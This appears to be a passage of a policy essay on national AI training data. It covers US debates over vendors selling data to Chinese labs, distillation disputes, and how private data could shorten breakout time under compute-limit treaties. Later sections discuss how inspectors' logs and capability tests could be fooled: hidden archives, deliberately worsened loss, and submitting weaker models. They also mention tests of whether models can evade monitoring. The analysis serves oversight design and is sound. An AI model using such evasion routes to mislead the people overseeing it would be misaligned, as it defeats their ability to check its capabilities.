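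Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, would use government contracts as leverage instead. He told the New York Post that a company doing business with the US government shouldn't also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI (King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Read literally, this would let a vendor keep Chinese customers that aren't on the Pentagon's list. Losing government contracts may also matter little to some companies. Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), and a vendor that earns more from Chinese labs could give up such work.

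Scale AI, an older American data company, takes a position like McCaul's. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), posted on the company's site on 5 December, says Scale has long refused to sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, and has lost revenue by refusing. Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale dropped a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. Fenkell wants every data supplier to the American military to serve only the United States and its allies and partners. Scale has a commercial interest in this standard because it sells to the military and already meets the standard, while Mercor and Surge might have to choose between the military and customers outside that group. Fenkell posted the statement while attending a defence conference with Scale's public-sector team. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 competes with Mercor, has also attacked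 the sales. The argument's loudest supporters in the industry would gain from it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Congress had not acted by early December, although Fenkell notes that two House committees recommended in November that it examine the sales. China may restrict data exports first. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limiting the transfer of their key training data abroad, according to Dagher.

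### Replies to the proposals

*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stresses how small the trade is, pointing out that only about 2% of one vendor's quarterly revenue came from China. This is a fair reply to the charge that American vendors depend on Chinese money. But a standard dataset can be cheap for a Chinese lab because an American lab has already paid to develop the method, so the vendor's revenue is a poor measure of what the buyers gain.

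Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would damage American open-source AI. Cai thinks only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own networks of experts could survive such a rule. This is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure. If Chinese sales bring in so little, losing them shouldn't put most vendors out of business, although AfterQuery might struggle without $50 million a year.

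A more serious objection is that China could build its own data industry. Kevin Xu expects China's shortage of good data vendors to be temporary and thinks a data industry is far easier to build than the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Investors soon acted as he expected. In September, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), which describes the deal, puts Chinese data companies half a year to a year behind American ones.

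The gap in quality may take longer to close than that gap in funding. Z Finance describes an order worth five million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. In the worst cases, the first 5% of a delivery is carefully labelled and the rest is padding. Chinese labs have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't help. If this continues, the surviving vendors should be much better. These private comparisons would also show what bought data is worth, but labs have no reason to publish them. A ban on American sales would also give China's vendors more customers, so it might delay Chinese labs for a year or two and then leave them with better suppliers at home.

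Controlling the experts would be harder than controlling the vendors. Roko's Basilisk notes that lawyers, doctors and engineers in dozens of countries do this work as contractors, and that a full restriction would have to specify which professional skills a person may sell abroad. Dagher avoids the problem by regulating companies, but a Chinese vendor could then try to hire the same people, and vendors outside the United States could take over the business. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, names Appen, an Australian company, as one existing supplier. These replacements would lack practice in managing experts. A founder told Epoch AI that the main value of the big data providers is that "they have the guys".

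### The accusations of distillation

A lab can also get some of the benefit of a rival's data by training on the rival's model. In ordinary distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a set of questions, and the developer trains a weaker one (the student) to reproduce the answers by minimising this loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gives that token. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the teacher wrote the text. Companies openly use the method on their own models, for instance to make a version small enough for a phone. The dispute is about labs that train on the output of a competitor's model against its owner's wishes.

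In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

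Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also said that month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The claim is plausible, since Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, but Anthropic did not object to training on models that their owners give away.

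Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that by late 2026 American labs were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. If the labs succeed, how quickly Chinese developers release their next models will be better evidence of distillation's effect than either opinion.

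### Xu's explanation

Xu thinks that labs distil because they lack data. The three labs that Anthropic accused in February are independent companies. It had not accused any of the labs inside large companies, which have other records to draw on. According to Xu, the independent labs most want written-out chains of reasoning, which they use in post-training to improve particular skills such as programming.

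The September advisory weakens this explanation, because Alibaba has a great deal of its own data and the agencies accused it anyway. Xu had allowed for this in June, writing that large companies might distil too but would depend on it less. Records of purchases and deliveries may not help with the reasoning that the labs want, so a company with huge archives can still be short of the right data.

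If SemiAnalysis and Anthropic are both right, Moonshot bought American environments and also distilled American models. Buying and copying work well together because a lab can use a teacher model's answers to get its own model started on a kind of task, then train it further in an environment.

Xu concludes that stopping distillation would set some labs back temporarily and hardly affect the large ones. Xu even suggests that allowing a little of it could keep a competitor behind, but this relies on the overly strict rule that a student can never be more capable than its teacher. In one of the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model trained on another model's text plus the original data did better than the model that wrote the text. A student can also improve further through RL. Still, a lab that only copies has to wait for each new teacher and learns little about how to build the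 next one.

### How much of a data advantage a model gives away

An owner gives away the most by publishing the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them has everything the model learned, can train it further, and can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, not just the token it outputs. Customers who rent access to a model get only its answers, but these still pass on a good deal of what it learned when the private data was used to train a general skill, because each answer is a worked example of that skill.

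Copying can save a lot of compute. On DeepSeek's sample of office and everyday tasks, an older DeepSeek model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%. If all the tasks were equally hard, the older model would need about eight attempts for each correct solution and GPT-5 fewer than two. For a task that the student always fails, one solution from a teacher may be more useful than any number of the student's own attempts. The teacher's attempts also run on its owner's chips, not those of the student's developer. Dagher quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that copying "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses".

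Student models learn statistical patterns from a teacher model about as easily as they learn skills. A state that rented out a medical model like Delphi-2M and let customers generate whole patient histories with it would give away most of the predictive value of its health records without releasing any of them.

Particular facts are much harder to copy. A model trained on a million laboratory reports may retain only some of the measurements, and a rival has to ask about each one without knowing which exist or which answers are fabricated. If the owner keeps the reports in a restricted database instead of training on them, outsiders who rent the model can't get them. A copy also doesn't include the graders, the experts or new measurements, such as the daily observations that weather models need.

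Open publication also returns some of the benefit to the seller's country. Moonshot and Z.ai released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, so American developers could download whatever those models had learned from environments that American companies had sold to China. To keep its advantage, a state would have to stop its labs from publishing as well as its vendors from selling. It could also reserve its best model for its officials and scientists, but it would then earn nothing from customers and lose the usage records that labs now turn into new training tasks.

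## What a data advantage would do to an equal limit on chips

Equal limits on chips mostly give two states time to respond if one of them cheats. The other needs to notice and act before the cheater has the capability they both gave up. The time from a party's decision to break an agreement until it has the forbidden capability is called breakout time. Better data can shorten one state's breakout time even if every chip stays where inspectors expect to find it.

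### Ten months with ordinary data

Suppose, for illustration, that each state can run 10^25 operations a month, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform at 40% of capacity, and that the forbidden capability takes 10^26 operations with data that both states have. Each then needs 10 months. A state whose private data gives it a compute multiplier of 1.5 needs 6.7 months, and one with a multiplier of 3 needs 3.3.

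This assumes that the data helps with all of the work. If it helps with only part of it, breakout time in months is:

T = 10 × ((1 − f) + f/m)

Here m is the multiplier and f is the fraction of the original compute used for work that needs less compute with the private data. With f = 0.2 and m = 3, breakout takes 8.7 months.

| Fraction of the work helped (f) | m = 1.5 | m = 3 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
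| 0.2 | 9.3 months | 8.7 months | 8.2 months |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 1 | 6.7 months | 3.3 months | 0.8 months |

When f, the share of the work that data can speed up, is 0.2, no dataset can bring the time below 8 months, because the other 80% of the work takes as long as before. So f often matters more than the multiplier, and most of the disagreement about national data is about f. Someone who thinks factory logs and patient records will make general models smarter is claiming a high f. A sceptic can accept that patient records greatly improve a medical model and still put f near zero for a model that does AI research.

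The answer therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. For robots that handle unfamiliar objects, f could be close to 1 for a state with far more recordings than its rival. For general reasoning, private data may help mainly in post-training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, which used tiny models, the best share of compute for RL was at most 32%. If private tasks helped only with that 32%, a multiplier of 3 would give 7.9 months. Nobody has published a value of f for a frontier model.

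If the forbidden capability is automated AI research, the most useful private data may be the AI labs' own code, experiment logs and internal discussions. Governments rarely include these when they list their data assets.

A shorter breakout also gives the cheater a longer lead. If the other state takes two months to notice and then immediately starts its own run, the cheater finishes two months ahead with equal data, or 5.3 months ahead with a multiplier of 1.5 on all the work.

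### Preparing before the decision

The formula measures time from a state's decision to cheat, but the state can do much of the data work before then. Scanning archives, cleaning records and paying experts to write tasks takes people, storage and ordinary processors, none of which count toward a limit on AI chips. Suppose the data needed for a multiplier of 1.5 takes four months to prepare. A state that starts preparing it after deciding to cheat, and waits for it before training, needs 10.7 months and so saves no time. If the data is ready when the state decides, it needs 6.7 months.

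Some data preparation uses AI chips, but not many. The largest runs in the grid of recipes and corpora took 10^19 operations, a millionth of the monthly allowance in this example, so a state could test many filters and stay well within its limit. Generating five trillion synthetic tokens with a model of 100 billion parameters takes about 10^24 operations, or three days' allowance, and a state could spread that over a year.

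RL tasks are harder to stockpile. Their difficulty has to suit the model, and a state can't check this for a model it hasn't trained yet. Training on each task still uses compute that counts toward the limit, and that compute often costs more than the task itself. A stockpile would mainly save the months that experts need to write and test the tasks.

This preparation also would not prove that a state meant to cheat. China's dataset programme and the Genesis Mission both collect and clean data on a large scale for industry and science, and few states would sign an agreement that banned such work.

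### Replacing missing data under the limit

A state without the private data can try to get the same gain from synthetic text or more practice in RL environments, but this uses part of its compute allowance. If it has to make the substitute after deciding to cheat, its breakout time is:

T = 10 × (1/m + s)

Here s is the compute spent on the substitute, as a fraction of the original 10^26 operations. If the substitute matches a multiplier of 1.5 and takes a sixth of the original compute to make, the state needs 8.3 months, compared with 6.7 for the owner of the real data. If making the substitute takes as much compute as the original run, as it might when most of a model's attempts at hard problems are discarded, the state needs 16.7 months and would do better with ordinary data.

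Without a limit, a rich state that lacks the data could rent more chips to make a substitute and finish at about the same time as a rival that has the data. Under a limit, it can't add chips, so the extra operations take extra months. Limiting chips therefore raises the value of data that a state already holds. The effect is weaker if the state without the data made its substitute years earlier, since it can then start training at once too.

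### What inspectors could see

Data is much easier to hide than large numbers of AI chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Even ten trillion tokens of text would fit on two large hard drives, and an inspector who found the drives couldn't tell from the outside whether they held training text.

Records of what the chips are doing would reveal more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload, publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. For research jobs, the log would include the code and datasets. Generating or filtering data would count as work on capabilities, and companies would separately report customer traffic that they later train on. Of the recent proposals, this one treats data in the most detail, though it covers companies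 rather than states.

The log would still miss a good deal. It measures chip-hours, so a thousand experts writing tasks would not appear in it until a model trained on their work. One dataset in the proposal's sample log is called "web-mix-v9", and an auditor couldn't tell from that name whether the mix includes a classified archive. The auditor could open the files, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors read their intelligence reports. Data that a vendor made on its own chips would also be hard to count, and Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the evasions that worry them most.

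They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If a state had 6% more compute than inspectors thought, its ten months would fall to 9.4. An unnoticed data multiplier of 1.5 on all the work would cut them to 6.7, so even very accurate chip counts wouldn't make up for not knowing about the data.

### How current proposals treat data

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. A limit on scale alone would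 be the same whatever data a developer trained on.

The restriction on research could reach further by covering work on better filters and RL environments. A state could then keep its archives but not lawfully learn how to get the most out of them. That line would be difficult to draw, since cleaning hospital records might serve a harmless medical model or a forbidden general one. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges the general problem of telling benign AI work from dangerous work.

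Proposals from the AI companies are mostly about domestic rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is about who holds which data. The essay mentions AI-written code for filtering data only as an example of "mundane and unremarkable" uses of AI inside companies. In the grid experiment, however, better selection of web pages produced most of the twelvefold gain.

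Amodei's speed limit would affect data indirectly. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models. This seems to mean that the new model couldn't write training tasks for its successor, though people and older models still could. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A data gap that saved one state three months would be similar in size to that delay, though the forecast is very uncertain and the ten-month example is invented.

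Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute, but does not include training data among these measurements.

### Lower limits

The simplest response to a possible data advantage is to set the limit low enough that even the state with better data would need a long time to break out. If the limit were halved, breakout would take 20 months with ordinary data and 13.3 months with a data multiplier of 1.5. Inspectors would have more time, but the gap between the two states would grow from 3.3 months to 6.7. A lower limit therefore helps if the main danger is that nobody notices cheating in time, but it doesn't help the state with worse data win a race once both have started.

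The margin would also shrink every year as public datasets improved. At the grid's rate, a factor of 1.51 a year, the ten months would fall to 2.9 after three years for both states. Recent disclosures suggest that a limit would have to start quite low. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Since June, the company has asked for legal duties on large developers to start at 10^25. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A reply points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

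Negotiators could instead give the state with better data fewer chips. If the multiplier were 1.5 on all the work, cutting that state's allowance by a third would restore its ten months. But the two states would have to agree on the multiplier, and each would have a reason to play down its own archives and exaggerate the other's.

### Sharing and declaring data

Sharing the data would remove the gap directly, but it would also bring the rival closer to the forbidden capability. If the data-rich state gave its rival all the data behind its multiplier of 1.5, both could break out in 6.7 months. The agreement would then also have to cut both chip limits by a third to get back to ten months.

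States already share weather archives and protein structures, and they might share robot recordings. They won't share weapons data, and patients have good reason to object to a foreign government training on their records. A state could also share most of a collection but withhold the best part, and its rival would struggle to prove it. The collections that are easiest to share probably improve general capabilities the least, so sharing data looks more useful for scientific cooperation than for equalising breakout times.

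A less demanding option is for each state to declare the datasets behind its large training runs, with their size and origin. Inspectors might check a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that nobody had swapped them later. A loose form would require little detail. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, has no breakdown by source. Even a strict form would cover only the data that a state had used, so it would miss an archive kept for a future breakout. A rival would also learn from a detailed declaration what to collect or steal.

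### Testing the finished models

Capability tests have the advantage that inspectors don't need to see the training data. Amodei had considered limits on research compute but now prefers capability thresholds administered by a qualified agency, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. A model that crossed such a threshold would face the same restrictions whether the gain came from chips, algorithms or a secret archive.

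The choice of test matters, though. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI measures it on unseen text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Training on submarine recordings might hardly change a model's score on that text. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token, as *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes.

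In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, according to 机器之心's account, is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in RL. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, and it would miss any advantage from private RL tasks. Capping pretraining might also push developers towards heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier.

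The remaining drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse while losing almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add broad capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would detect many effects of better data, but 机器之心's description of the list doesn't include any record of the data itself. Kaplan also argues that a company can't easily fake a low capability score without selling a worse product. That safeguard is weaker for a state, which could submit a model trained without its secret archive and doesn't have to sell any model.

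Inspectors would have to test unreleased models too. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the same index in November, while its best released model scored 179.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but a weapons laboratory is unlikely to admit a rival government's inspectors.

If two states open their models to testing, inspectors could compare the scores with the number of operations each state used in training. A consistent gap would give a rough multiplier for the combined effect of data and algorithms, and inspectors wouldn't need to separate the two to estimate breakout time. A state could defeat the comparison by keeping its best archive out of every model it submitted, but those models would lack the archive's benefits until the state was ready to cheat.
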